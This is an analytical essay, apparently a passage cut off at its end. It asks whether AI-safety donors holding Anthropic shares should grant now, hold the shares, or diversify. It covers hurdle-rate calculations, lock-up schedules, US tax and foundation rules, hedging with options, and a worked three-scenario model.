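In the example, D is 1.70 and F is 1.70/1.40, or about 1.21. If the donor has a chance p of finding a project k times as good as the current favorite, F is 1 + p(k − 1). A one-in-five chance of finding something twice as good gives 1.2, so the reader's guess seems plausible for a donor who is still learning about the field. For an experienced grantmaker with a list of projects ready to fund, F is probably closer to 1.

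D matters more than F, and people in this debate assume very different values for D. With Kaufman's tenfold rise in funding, D is about 9. Even with the same allowance for flexibility, a donor would need to multiply the money by about 7.5 in a year for waiting to be worthwhile.

### Shares that grow faster than the hurdle

A 40% return is high, but AI investors have often earned it. One commenter calculated that an investor who bought a mix of Google, Nvidia and TSMC shares, borrowing a dollar for every dollar of their own, would have earned about 64% a year from early 2021. That clears the 40% hurdle but not the 70% one, and the commenter admitted to choosing the companies with hindsight. The donation adviser who made the spring 2026 forecasts expected Anthropic to grow by about 80% a year, which would clear both.

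The hurdle rate can be misleading, however, because it treats D as fixed. Suppose shares will either triple or halve within a year, with equal chances. The expected return is 75%. If they triple, other donors are rich too and $1 granted today is worth $3 next year. If they halve, $1 today is worth $1 next year. Compared with granting now, waiting does

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\frac{3}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\frac{0.5}{1} = 0.75$$

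times as much good, or 0.91 times with the allowance for flexibility. The funder should grant now, although the expected return is above both hurdles. A funder whose shares move independently of other donors' wealth can use the simple hurdle, but a holder of Anthropic shares shouldn't.

### Whether the field can absorb more money

If good projects are already fully funded, early grants would mostly be wasted. Kaufman expected the organizations he supports to become limited by how fast they can grow, which raises this concern.

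Coefficient Giving's experience suggests that good projects were still waiting for funding in 2025. The team that makes its technical AI safety grants tripled in size over about a year, and its grants more than tripled. Julian Hazell, who works there, reported that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. Apparently, a shortage of people to evaluate projects had been limiting the team's grants. Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants.

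A donor who can judge projects in a field they know well therefore supplies a scarce skill, while one who needs an adviser must wait for one alongside other donors. Small grants can achieve a lot. One grantmaker described a recipient who lived on $2,000 a year, and another whose £10,000 for six months of study led to what was then the third most upvoted research post on a leading alignment forum. These are hand-picked successes, and upvotes are a poor measure of research, but the sums are small enough that a funder could afford many failures.

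The greater danger is that a new organization will count on future funding that doesn't arrive. In 2022, FTX's money seemed to have roughly doubled the funding for AI safety, and people left their jobs to start organizations. A few months later, they were competing with many more applicants for the amount of money available before FTX. A funder that starts a group in 2026 expecting Anthropic's donors to take over in 2027 should keep enough in safe assets to renew the grant if they don't.

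### Large funders with unspent money

Some donors doubt that money will become much less useful, because plenty of it is already available. One critic of the 2025 argument thought Coefficient Giving could already spend ten times as much as it did. The critic attributed the gap to too little willingness to take risks and a failure to scale up grantmaking, and saw no reason for either to change within two years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reportedly has several hundred million dollars and paid out about $30 million in 2025.

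Another critic argued that large funders who expect the wave should spend more before it and less after, until a dollar does about the same good in each year. Small donors would then have no reason to give early. Coefficient Giving has increased its grants quickly, but a funder that is short of evaluators can't move money between years so easily.

Whether a small donor should give before the new donors do depends on the project. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI safety opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar, because they include work that Good Ventures is badly placed to fund. If the new donors also avoid that work, it will still need money after they start giving. For example, Transformer expects groups that campaign to pause AI to get little from Anthropic's staff. A donor who supports these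 groups gains little by giving first, though an election might still be a reason to hurry.

By contrast, Anthropic's donors are likely to give generously to young groups that test AI models or do alignment research, so another donor's dollar will lose value fastest there. Granting before these donors start giving is therefore most advantageous for promising groups that they would like but that don't exist yet or are still too small to attract them. That partly contradicts the 2026 advocate, who wanted early donors to concentrate on work that large funders avoid.

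### Checking the advice against Anthropic's share price

Anyone who sold Anthropic shares early gave up a large gain. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Nine months later, the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, or 3.9 times as much. Existing shareholders gained less than that because some of the increase belongs to new shares.

Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists the price per share in each funding round. Anthropic split each share into ten on September 17, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), so the table shows Forge's pre-split prices divided by ten.

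| Funding round | Valuation | Price per share | Growth in valuation by the listing | Growth in share price by the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $14.10 | 8.2 times | 5.9 times |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $25.91 | 3.9 times | 3.2 times |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $58.90 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

Dividing each valuation by the share price gives about 14.7 billion shares in February and 18.1 billion at the listing, an increase of 23%. Anthropic sold 1.1 billion of the new shares in the offering and another 313 million privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It had also issued shares in the May funding round. Selling new shares increases the company's valuation by the cash investors pay for them, but doesn't make existing shares worth more.

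Shares given to charity bring in no cash, so other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors the resulting non-cash expense before the listing.

In early 2026, Anthropic offered to arrange sales of up to $6 billion of staff shares at a $350 billion valuation, according to *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026). That valuation is the $380 billion figure minus the $30 billion of new cash, so the price per share was probably close to $25.91. Staff sold about $5 billion of shares, with each person limited to $10 million.

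The shares gained 220% in the nine months between early 2026 and the listing, so selling them early to make grants beat holding only if a dollar did at least 3.2 times as much good in early 2026 as at the listing. A hurdle rate of 40% a year requires a gain of only 29% over nine months, so holding was clearly better on this simple test.

Three complications make the comparison less clear. First, the answer depends on which day's share price is used. AiSeek reports a low of $73.85 in the week after the listing, 2.9 times the February price, while EconoTimes reports a December 3 close of $119.68, 4.6 times the February price. Most staff can't sell at either price, and their grants depend on the price in spring 2027 or later.

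Early sellers may also have accepted a price that was already out of date. In spring 2026, the donation adviser thought an open market would have valued Anthropic at $600 billion. If so, a seller at the February price gave up more than a third of the shares' value. That was a good reason to wait for a better price, but it depended on the terms of one private sale and has little bearing on selling listed shares today.

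Finally, the comparison depends on how much the value of a dollar has changed as well as on share prices, and nobody has measured that change. The 2025 group considered what might happen if Anthropic grew fivefold again, and thought it conceivable that several employees would set up their own counterparts to Coefficient Giving. The share price had multiplied by 5.9 by the listing and by 8.5 by December 3. If the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, and the field spent $300 million in 2025, its yearly budget would have to reach about $2.5 billion before a grant made in September 2025 did as much good as holding the shares until December 2026. That could happen if a large part of Anthropic's donations goes to AI safety, but probably won't if only 2% does.

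Even a complete comparison of one outcome wouldn't show whether holding was wise. Suppose a donor in February gave the shares a 30% chance of rising to 3.2 times their price by November and a 70% chance of losing 60%. The expected gain was 24%, below the nine-month hurdle of 29%, so granting was the right decision given those beliefs. The shares' later rise is some evidence that the donor's odds were too pessimistic, but it is only one observation of a very volatile company, and events with a 30% chance happen often.

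Anthropic also gets so much attention because it succeeded. In early 2022, many effective altruists would have named FTX as the company whose shares donors should hold, but it was bankrupt by the end of that year. If donors had followed the same advice to bring grants forward when they held legitimately earned shares in another company that later collapsed, they would now look very wise.

The gain since February doesn't help a funder decide what to do with shares it can sell now. To meet a 40% hurdle, shares priced at $119.68 need an expected price of about $168 in a year, which would make Anthropic worth roughly $3 trillion if it issued no more shares. A 70% hurdle requires about $203, or $3.7 trillion. On the day Anthropic listed, Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion and Microsoft $3.8 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

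## Selling, donating and granting in practice

Most people who hold Anthropic shares for charity can't sell them yet, whatever hurdle rate they use, but they can still plan. The first step is to find out when the shares can be sold. Holders can then choose who will own them, and after that reduce their exposure to Anthropic and set aside cash for grantees. The legal rules described here are American, and several vary by state.

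### Finding out what is free to sell

A *lock-up* is a period after a stock-market listing in which insiders are not allowed to sell their shares. Canelakes reports that most Anthropic holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end in mid-May 2027. It could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, until November 18, 2027, or until shortly after the third-quarter results. Some of their shares can become available to sell around the 180-day mark.

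Many shares can be sold well before those final dates. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports the prospectus's release schedule. The table also shows the value of each batch at $120 a share.

| Date | Shares released, up to | Value at $120 |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million | $38 billion |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million | $36 billion |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million | $36 billion |
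| January 19 | 353 million | $42 billion |
| February 2 | 353 million | $42 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | $204 billion |

The first batch belonged to directors and officers other than the founders, and to current and former staff and consultants. More batches follow each later earnings report. An employee's agreement determines how many of their shares are in each batch, so it is the document to read first.

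Donors may assume that a lock-up stops sales but not gifts, but the Associated Press reports that for many Anthropic employees it restricts both.

Some people still can't trade freely when a lock-up ends, either. Someone who knows that an unreleased model has failed its tests can't legally sell before the public finds out. The usual solution is a *pre-set trading plan*, known in the US as a 10b5-1 plan. The holder fixes the amounts, dates or prices in advance, while they have no inside information, and a broker carries out the trades. Ordinary employees must wait at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days and sometimes 120, so an officer who wants to sell in mid-May should adopt a plan by mid-January. Gifts need the same care, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considers that a donor can break insider-trading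 law by giving shares to a charity that is about to sell them.

Founders and top executives also face a limit on how many shares they can sell. In any three months, each can sell no more than 1% of the class of shares or one average week's trading, whichever is greater. Anthropic has about 7.73 billion Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, so 1% is about 77 million shares. The average founder has pledged about 193 million shares.

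Hedging with options or short sales would have much the same effect as selling, but lock-up agreements and company policies usually forbid insiders to do it. Some employees could reduce their exposure by selling shares they own in other AI companies, if they have no inside information relevant to those companies.

Waiting for a lock-up to end can be expensive. Pau reports in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, even before November's technology sell-off. Employees who kept their shares lost money, as did investors who bought at the offering.

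### Choosing who will own the shares

Donating shares before selling them can avoid a large tax bill. Suppose a California founder has $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing. Federal and state taxes on the gain can reach about 37%, so selling first could leave the founder about $630,000 to give. If the founder donates the shares instead, the charity can sell them and keep the full $1 million. Employees who have already paid income tax on the shares' value save less this way, because only the gain since then is taxable.

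| Who owns the shares | Deduction for listed shares | Payout deadline | Lobbying groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operating charity | Up to 30% of income a year | None | Charities may do a limited amount of lobbying |
| A donor-advised fund | Up to 30% of income a year | None | Generally closed to them |
| A private foundation | Up to 20% of income a year | 5% of assets a year | May not earmark grants for lobbying |
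| The donor | None until the donor gives to a charity | None | Free to give |

Donors can carry unused deductions forward for five years, but a very large gift will still exceed what they can deduct in that time. An employee who earns $1 million a year and gives $10 million of shares can deduct $300,000 a year for six years, or $1.8 million in all. Donors can therefore deduct more of a large gift if they make it in a year when they also sell a lot of shares and have a high taxable income. Locked-up shares may also need a professional valuation, which could be below the market price.

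A donor-advised fund is the simplest choice for someone who wants the deduction now and hasn't picked any grantees. Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy, whose chief executive, Adam Nash, told the Associated Press that people in AI are already giving. That may be true of Daffy's customers, but they have no obligation to keep giving. Canelakes illustrates the gap between funding an account and funding charities with Anthropic's November pledge of $50 million to a donor-advised fund for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits. The first grants totaled $500,000.

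A mission hedger also needs to ask what the provider will do with the shares. Many providers sell donated stock as soon as they receive it, and the donor can only advise on how to invest the proceeds. At a private foundation, the donor's own board decides when to sell, but the foundation pays a 1.39% tax on its investment gains, files public accounts and follows the stricter rules described below.

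Money kept outside all of these vehicles can still fund political work. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, and Canelakes classifies the gift as policy spending rather than charity. When it announced the donation, Anthropic backed rules that would make AI developers test dangerous models and submit to independent evaluation. A donor-advised fund couldn't ordinarily support a campaign of that kind. Donors can often give such a group shares directly. They get no deduction but generally avoid tax on the gain, so selling first would waste money here too.

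### What a matched gift delivers

Anthropic matches share donations 3-to-1 for longer-serving employees and 1-to-1 for newer staff. Older job advertisements offered the 3-to-1 match on up to half of an employee's shares, and later ones offered the 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter.

Suppose an employee donates 8,333 shares, worth $1 million at $120 each. With the 3-for-1 match, the company adds 25,000 shares and the charitable account holds $4 million. With the 1-for-1 match, it holds $2 million. If the account can't sell until the price has fallen to November's low of $73.85, the 3-for-1 matched gift is worth $2.46 million. The price would have to fall by more than three quarters for that gift to be worth less than the employee's original $1 million.

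The Associated Press reports that Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares. According to Anthropic's registration statement, these shares carry no votes and generally become ordinary Class A shares when sold to an outsider. The charity can therefore sell them like any others once any restrictions on selling them end, but it gives up influence over the company. Some charities with voting shares have also given up that influence. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes two irrevocable agreements that let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cast the votes of two charitable shareholders.

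The larger cost to the donor is that the money has to stay charitable. Let a dollar for lobbying do L times as much good as a dollar for a charity. The employee could give $1 million of shares to a lobbying group, which does L million units of good. Or they could make the matched gift, deduct $1 million, and pass on the tax saving of up to $350,000 to the same lobbying group. The two choices are equal when

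$$L = 4 + 0.35L \quad\text{or}\quad L = \frac{4}{0.65} \approx 6.2$$

The threshold is 3.1 with a 1-for-1 match and 1.5 without one. All three thresholds are for an employee with enough income to use the whole deduction, and they exclude state tax.

The group that urged early selling in 2025 warned donors not to put money in donor-advised funds unless they were sure they wanted to support only charities. It thought the best policy work was worth far more than anything charities could do, even after counting the tax advantages of charitable giving. A donor who agrees might accept a threshold of 1.5, but accepting 6.2 requires a much stronger claim about lobbying. Since the match has a cap, employees can donate up to the cap and keep some of their other shares for political gifts.

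### Rules for US foundations

A private foundation has to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, in grants and the reasonable costs of making them. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Pathways to Alignment of Assets with Mission* reports that US private foundations held $1.64 trillion at the end of 2024, which implies a minimum payout of about $82 billion. They reportedly granted $105 billion that year, or 6.4% of those assets.

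The 5% minimum payout hardly matters to a safety funder that plans to grant 10% to 20% a year, unless its shares crash. The foundation calculates the minimum from its average assets over one year and has until the end of the next year to pay it. If its shares averaged $120 million in 2027 and fell to $40 million in 2028, it would still owe $6 million, or 15% of what it had left. A foundation that holds only one stock may have to sell shares at the low price to pay that.

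Federal law also limits how much of one company a foundation can own. The foundation and its insiders, including major donors and their families, may not together hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that owns no more than 2% of the voting stock and 2% of the total value of the shares is exempt, however much its insiders own. If a gift pushes a foundation over the limit, the foundation normally has five years to sell the excess, and the IRS can allow five more for unusually large gifts. Similar limits apply to donor-advised funds.

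Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, so 2% of its value is about 268 million shares. A foundation with one million shares is far below that, and even the average founder's whole pledge is only 1.4% of the company. But if all seven founders gave their pledged shares to one foundation, it would own about 10%. The founders would count as the foundation's insiders, and their special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so the foundation would probably have to sell most of its stake within the deadline.

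The duty to diversify comes from state law. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which requires charities to diversify their investments unless special circumstances mean the fund serves its purposes better without diversification. Under the act, boards must also consider whether an asset has a special relationship to the charity's purposes.

A board could argue that mission hedging is a special circumstance of this kind. It would need to record why it expects the shares to rise when grants do the most good, how much it will hold for that reason, and what would make it sell. The argument could support an extra holding in AI shares, but it is much less convincing for a foundation with everything in Anthropic, because in the earlier calculations hedging alone could justify only a small holding. The act requires boards to decide within a reasonable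 time whether to keep or sell donated shares, though boards sometimes treat the shares as a legacy and put off the decision.

Another federal rule penalizes private foundations for investments risky enough to endanger their mission. It doesn't apply to shares a donor gives, but regulators look closely at borrowing to invest, short selling and options. The leveraged portfolio that Michael Dickens recommends could therefore expose a private foundation to penalties as well as large losses, and income from investments bought with borrowed money may be taxable.

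### Selling in stages

Once the shares are free, a small funder could sell all of them within days. Some sell in equal monthly amounts instead and believe they are reducing risk, but each month's delay leaves them exposed for longer. If the shares have volatility σ and the funder sells evenly over T years, the standard deviation of its total proceeds is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{T}{3}}$$

of their starting value. At 60% volatility, selling over six months leaves an uncertainty of about 24%, and selling over a year leaves 35%. Selling at once leaves none. Staged sales do protect the funder from regretting one badly chosen day, and a taxable holder can spread the gains over several years. A charity pays little or no tax when it sells, so it has less reason to wait.

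A very large holder has to sell in stages because its own sales push the price down. Traders often estimate this effect with a rule of thumb:

$$\text{fall in price} \approx \sigma_{\text{day}}\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where Q is the number of shares for sale, V is a normal day's trading volume, and σ_day is daily volatility. A yearly volatility of 60% is about 3.8% a day. If 200 million Anthropic shares trade on a normal day, which is a guess, then selling one million would lower the price by less than 0.3%. Selling the founders' 1.35 billion pledged shares would lower it by about 10%, and selling all three billion shares intended for charity would lower it by about 15%. The rule comes from much smaller trades, so these last two figures are only rough.

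Zach Stein-Perlman got a similar estimate from Claude, which said that selling 10% of the company evenly over the six months after the listing would lower the price by 8%, though Stein-Perlman called the figure unstable. Both estimates are small compared with the benefit of diversifying out of such a volatile stock.

MarketWatch columnist Michael Kramer thinks the release of so many shares could push the price down over the next year. The releases up to February alone could more than double the number of shares available to trade. But buyers can see the same schedule, so the price should already reflect it. The stock was at about $88 when Kramer wrote and has since risen by more than a third. In a 2001 study of 1,948 lock-ups, Laura Field and Gordon Hanka found that shares did about 1.5% worse than expected over the three days around the end of a lock-up, a loss too small to justify a rushed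 decision by a donor.

### Moving into a basket, or buying options

A funder that wants to stay invested in AI can use the proceeds to buy a broader basket of AI shares, but it should check how much of the basket still depends on the company whose shares it sold. Amazon and Google both have agreements to fund Anthropic, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. According to Rijo, Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt as payment for leased chips. If Anthropic fails, all three will lose a customer and may lose their investments. Funders can also own more AI shares than they realize. Geraldine Watson of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund told Nonprofit Quarterly that for many years most foundations didn't really know where their money was invested.

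Taxable holders sometimes join an *exchange fund*, in which many investors pool their shares and each gets a stake in the pool without an immediate tax bill. They usually have to stay seven years to get the full benefit, which is too long for a donor who expects advanced AI in five years.

Options can limit losses without a sale. A *put option* gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. The standard pricing formula gives these one-year costs for a $120 share, with 60% volatility and 5% interest:

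| Protection | Cost per share | Share of holding's value |
|---|---|---|
| Put at $120, covers any fall | $25 | 21% |
| Put at $84, covers falls beyond 30% | $8.50 | 7% |
| Put at $84, paid for by giving up gains above about $220 | $0 | 0% |

Real prices will differ from the formula's, and protection against large falls often costs more. Even the cheaper put would cost a foundation with $120 million of shares about $8.5 million a year, as much as many of its grants combined.

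The combination in the last row, known as a *collar*, can cost nothing upfront, but it gives up the largest gains. This is a drawback for a mission hedger, because those gains may come in the futures where safety money does the most good. A hedger who wants to keep them could sell most of the shares and use a small part of the proceeds to buy *call options*, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The most the hedger can lose on the calls is what it paid for them. But calls expire, so if AI takes off a month after expiry, the funder gets nothing from them.

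### Granting before the shares come free

A donor whose shares are locked up but who thinks grants are urgent could borrow money and grant it now. Lock-ups often forbid using the shares as collateral, so the lender may want a house or other investments instead.

When a lender does accept the shares, a fall in price can force a sale. Suppose a funder with one million shares at $120 borrows $40 million, and the loan must stay below half the shares' value. At $80 a share the funder reaches the limit. Anthropic traded below that price in the week of November 23. At $60 the funder would have to sell a third of its shares to get back within the limit, and at $50 it would have to sell 60%. If the shares are still locked up, it would need cash from somewhere else.

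Donors who borrow to give cash can also lose the benefits of giving shares. The California founder would have to sell about $1.59 million of shares to repay $1 million after tax, although deducting the cash gift would recover some of that. An employee who gives borrowed cash may lose the match, which applies to donated shares. With a 3-for-1 match, borrowing would be worthwhile only if $1 million granted today did at least as much good as $4 million of shares in the spring. The donor also can't have a private foundation repay the loan, because the law forbids foundations from paying their donors' personal debts.

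A swap with another donor is usually cheaper. Suppose a foundation with cash plans to grant $1 million to a research group in June 2027. It could instead grant $1 million now to a project the Anthropic employee considers urgent, and the employee could fund the research group in June. With the 3-for-1 match, the employee could provide that $1 million by donating only $250,000 of their own shares. The foundation takes the risk that the shares fall or the employee changes their mind, so it should agree only if it could pay for both grants itself.

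Swaps can also get around the limits of a donor-advised fund. One participant in the 2025 debate suggested that a donor with money stuck in such a fund could support another donor's favorite charity, while the other donor gave the same amount to a lobbying group. Both should ask a lawyer first, because donors aren't allowed to receive more than an incidental benefit from the fund's grants. Swapping gifts to political candidates this way could break US law, which forbids making campaign contributions in someone else's name.

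### Setting aside cash for grantees

Nonprofits are already preparing for money they haven't yet received. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, told the Associated Press that it had secured investments to build a supply chain for the mobile phones its recipients need. An AI safety group that hires staff in expectation of such money could be in trouble if its funder's shares fall, as many FTX grantees were when FTX collapsed in 2022.

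A funder can avoid passing this risk on by selling enough shares to cover a grant commitment on the same day it makes the commitment. Suppose it promises a group $10 million now and $10 million in each of the next two years. If safe bonds yield 4%, the funder needs about $29 million today, so it would sell about 240,000 of its million shares at $120. It should buy bonds that mature when the grants are due, because longer-term bonds can lose value by the time the funder has to sell them.

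If the foundation keeps the shares and sells some each year, the number it must sell depends on the price. It would sell 83,000 shares for the first grant. The other two grants would take another 333,000 shares if the price then fell by half, or 667,000 if it fell by three quarters. In the latter case, three years of grants to one group would use up three quarters of the foundation's shares.

Funders should promise grantees a dollar amount. A grantee promised 83,000 shares a year can't know whether it will be able to pay its staff. If the funder can only give shares, the grantee should sell them as soon as it is allowed to and hire only as many people as the cash can support.

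## Comparing the strategies on one worked case

A funder that knows when it can sell and what it has promised to grantees still has to choose between granting, holding and diversifying. This section uses an invented case to compare all three in the same unit. The numbers are illustrative, and a funder that disagrees with them can substitute its own.

The funder owns shares in one AI company and is free to sell them. A dollar it grants today does 1 unit of good. The funder can also wait two years, keeping the dollar in the AI shares or a diversified portfolio, and grant whatever it is then worth.

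| Future | Probability | AI share | Diversified portfolio | Good done by a dollar then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boom:* AI advances fast and the company prospers | 50% | ×2.5 | ×1.25 | v |
| *Lost race:* AI advances fast but this company's shares fall | 20% | ×0.5 | ×1.1 | 1 |
| *Disappointment:* AI falls short and AI shares crash | 30% | ×0.2 | ×0.8 | 0.7 |

The value of a dollar in a boom stays unknown, as v, because people disagree about it so much.

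Anthropic's shares, at $120 in this case, would rise to $300 in a boom and fall to $24 in a disappointment. That 80% loss is more plausible than it may sound. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked about five people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. The replies also suggested that grants might be worth much less after a crash, and that Anthropic employees expect an AI slowdown to drag down the whole economy. The case includes mild versions of both effects. Chen, who co-founded the charitable funding platform Manifund, added that a government might shut Anthropic down in favor of a competitor, which would be a lost race.

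### Break-even values

Multiplying each future's probability by the money and by the good a dollar does gives the expected good from each strategy:

$$\text{hold} = 0.5(2.5)v + 0.2(0.5)(1) + 0.3(0.2)(0.7) = 1.25v + 0.142$$

$$\text{diversify} = 0.5(1.25)v + 0.2(1.1)(1) + 0.3(0.8)(0.7) = 0.625v + 0.388$$

If a dollar does half as much good in a boom as it does today, granting now yields 1 unit of good, holding yields 0.767 and diversifying yields 0.70. Granting now therefore does the most good, even though the AI shares gain 41% on average.

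Holding beats granting now if v is above 0.69, and it beats diversifying if v is above 0.39. A funder that has nothing good to grant to this year can therefore justify keeping its shares if v is above 0.39.

The chance of a crash matters too. Suppose it is 10%, as Claude estimated, instead of 30%. If the other 20 percentage points go to the boom, holding beats granting now once v passes 0.51. If they go to the lost race, the threshold is 0.63. At a v of 0.5, granting now is still better in both cases.

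### How much a dollar might do in a boom

Suppose the good done by the whole field grows with the logarithm of its spending. If its budget grows to B times its present size in a boom, and the same budget does u times as much good as it would today, then

$$v = \frac{u}{B}$$

If new giving matches Nan Ransohoff's estimate and 2% of it goes to safety, which is a guess, B is 3.5. For holding to beat granting now, money would then have to become 2.4 times as useful at a given budget. Much of the new money also depends on the AI boom. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) linked $40 billion a year of future funding to the stock market listings of two AI companies.

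Carol N gives an extreme example of this. A donor with $1 billion supplies half of this year's philanthropic funding. New donors then add $100 billion a year of giving. If the donor waits until both amounts have grown tenfold, the donor's $10 billion is 1% of a trillion-dollar total. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of the total, each dollar does one five-hundredth as much good as it would have this year, so v is 0.002. Growth in share prices accounts for only a factor of ten of that decline. The remaining factor of fifty comes from new donors, and a safety funder should count only those who will fund safety work.

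On Forethought's podcast, MacAskill and Davidson forecast much higher gains, which lower the value of v above which holding beats granting now. That threshold is 0.17 for a tenfold gain in the boom and 0.017 for a hundredfold gain. A funder who accepts their forecasts can therefore believe that grants will lose most of their value and still decide to wait. If Carol N's v is right, however, granting now is still better.

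Delay also reduces the value of money in all three futures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan. If every later dollar is worth 20% less, the boom value needed, measured before this discount, rises from 0.69 to 0.89.

### How much of the case for holding is a forecast

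The AI share's expected multiple is 1.41, or about 19% a year. The diversified portfolio's is 1.085, or about 4% a year. Apart from any hedging motive, a funder who uses these numbers is betting that its company will beat the diversified portfolio by about 15 percentage points a year.

Lowering the share's boom multiple from 2.5 to 1.85 removes that bet, because both investments then have the same expected multiple, 1.085. Under this assumption, holding beats granting only if v is above 0.93 and beats diversifying only if v is above 0.82. Even when v is 1, the choice makes little difference, since holding yields 1.07 units, diversifying 1.01 and granting now 1.

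The figure of 0.82 is the average good a dollar does in the two futures without a boom. Only the average matters because the AI share ends up 0.6 behind the diversified portfolio in both. Hedging helps if a dollar does more good in a boom than that average, and hurts if it does less.

*When to diversify?* separates expected financial returns from the covariance between those returns and the good a dollar does. Applying the same split to the original advantage of holding over diversifying shows how much of it comes from higher expected returns and how much from hedging.

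| Value of a dollar in a boom (v) | From higher expected returns | From hedging | Total advantage over diversifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.21 | −0.15 | +0.07 |
| 0.82 | +0.27 | 0 | +0.27 |
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.08 | +0.38 |
| 1.5 | +0.38 | +0.31 | +0.69 |

The first row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. If v is between 0.69 and 0.82, holding is the best strategy even though the hedge works against the funder. When v is 1, hedging accounts for about a fifth of holding's advantage, and it accounts for more than half only if v is above 1.7. Someone who says they hold AI shares as a hedge but also expects other donors to be rich in a boom is probably relying on a forecast of high returns.

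### When diversifying wins

Diversifying is not the best strategy at any value of v in this case. It beats granting now only if v is above 0.98, where holding is much better than both. It beats holding only if v is below 0.39, where granting now is better still. If value is proportional to money, mixing strategies doesn't help either, because putting half the money in each of two strategies achieves the average of their results, which can't exceed the better result.

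This result depends on money being worth little after a crash. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, Lewars (2026) instead expects a philanthropic dollar to be worth most then, because most of the effective altruism movement's funding would collapse along with AI valuations. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* gives a different reason why money could be valuable after a crash, which is that shares may crash because AI is going badly.

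If a dollar does 2 units of good after a crash instead of 0.7, then at a v of 0.5 diversifying yields 1.01 units, compared with 1 for granting now and 0.85 for holding. Under this assumption, diversifying is the best strategy when v is between 0.48 and 0.77. For diversifying to be best at any value of v, a dollar must do at least about 1.6 units of good after a crash.

Diversifying can also be the best strategy if the funder has few good grants to make today. In the version with equal expected returns, if the last dollar granted now does only 0.85 units, diversifying is best when v is between 0.74 and 0.82. A small change in any input could eliminate this narrow range.

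Three futures are also too few to describe real markets. *When to diversify?* warns that an analysis with a handful of scenarios can easily miss important features, and prefers an approximation based on volatilities and correlations. The AI share in this case has an implied volatility of about 80% a year, more than the 60% that Todd calculated for Nvidia. A funder who thinks 80% is too high would need to assume a smaller boom and a milder crash.

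### Why a mixture is usually better

Diminishing returns change the answer for a large funder. Suppose one with $100 million pays for nearly all the work in its part of the field, and the good it does grows with the logarithm of what it spends at each date. The values v, 1 and 0.7 now compare what a given budget achieves in each future with what it would achieve today. If the funder grants g, holds h in AI shares and puts d into the diversified portfolio, it maximizes

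$$\ln g + 0.5v\ln(2.5h+1.25d) + 0.2\ln(0.5h+1.1d) + 0.21\ln(0.2h+0.8d)$$

where the last weight is the crash's 30% probability times 0.7. The table gives the best mix, in millions of dollars, with and without the forecast that the AI share will beat the diversified portfolio.

| v | Grant now | AI shares, high returns expected | Diversified, high returns expected | AI shares, equal returns | Diversified, equal returns |
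|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 18 | 29 | 0 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 46 | 34 | 20 | 14 | 40 |

When v is 1, a dollar in AI shares yields 1.39 units, so the simple comparison favors holding everything. With diminishing returns, the funder should hold only 18% of its money in AI shares, because the share gains 41% on average but its compound return at these odds is about −8% a year, compared with about 3% for the diversified portfolio. Keeping all its ungranted money in the AI share would harm the funder's plans as much as losing 15% of that money, while diversifying all of it would harm them as much as losing 5%.

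Without the forecast of high returns, the funder should hold AI shares only if v is above 1.1. That condition is hard to meet if other safety donors will also be rich in a boom.

The amounts in the first column are probably too high for most funders. The case has only two dates, so it doesn't allow for spreading grants over several years.

Promises to grantees are a reason to choose an even safer mixture. Suppose the funder has told its grantees to expect $20 million in two years. To be sure of having that much after a disappointment, it would need $100 million in AI shares today, which is everything it has. It would need $25 million in the diversified portfolio, or about $18.5 million in two-year bonds that yield 4%. It makes sense to set aside the bonds first, then choose a mixture for the rest.

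Granting now is also risky, because the 1 unit of good is an average over grants that mostly fail and a few that do very well. Lewars uses venture capital as a guide, where about 4% of investments return more than ten times the money. Lewars calculates that at that rate, a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of no big success. A donor can reduce this risk without keeping any money back by giving through a fund that makes dozens of grants.

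### How the answer differs between funders

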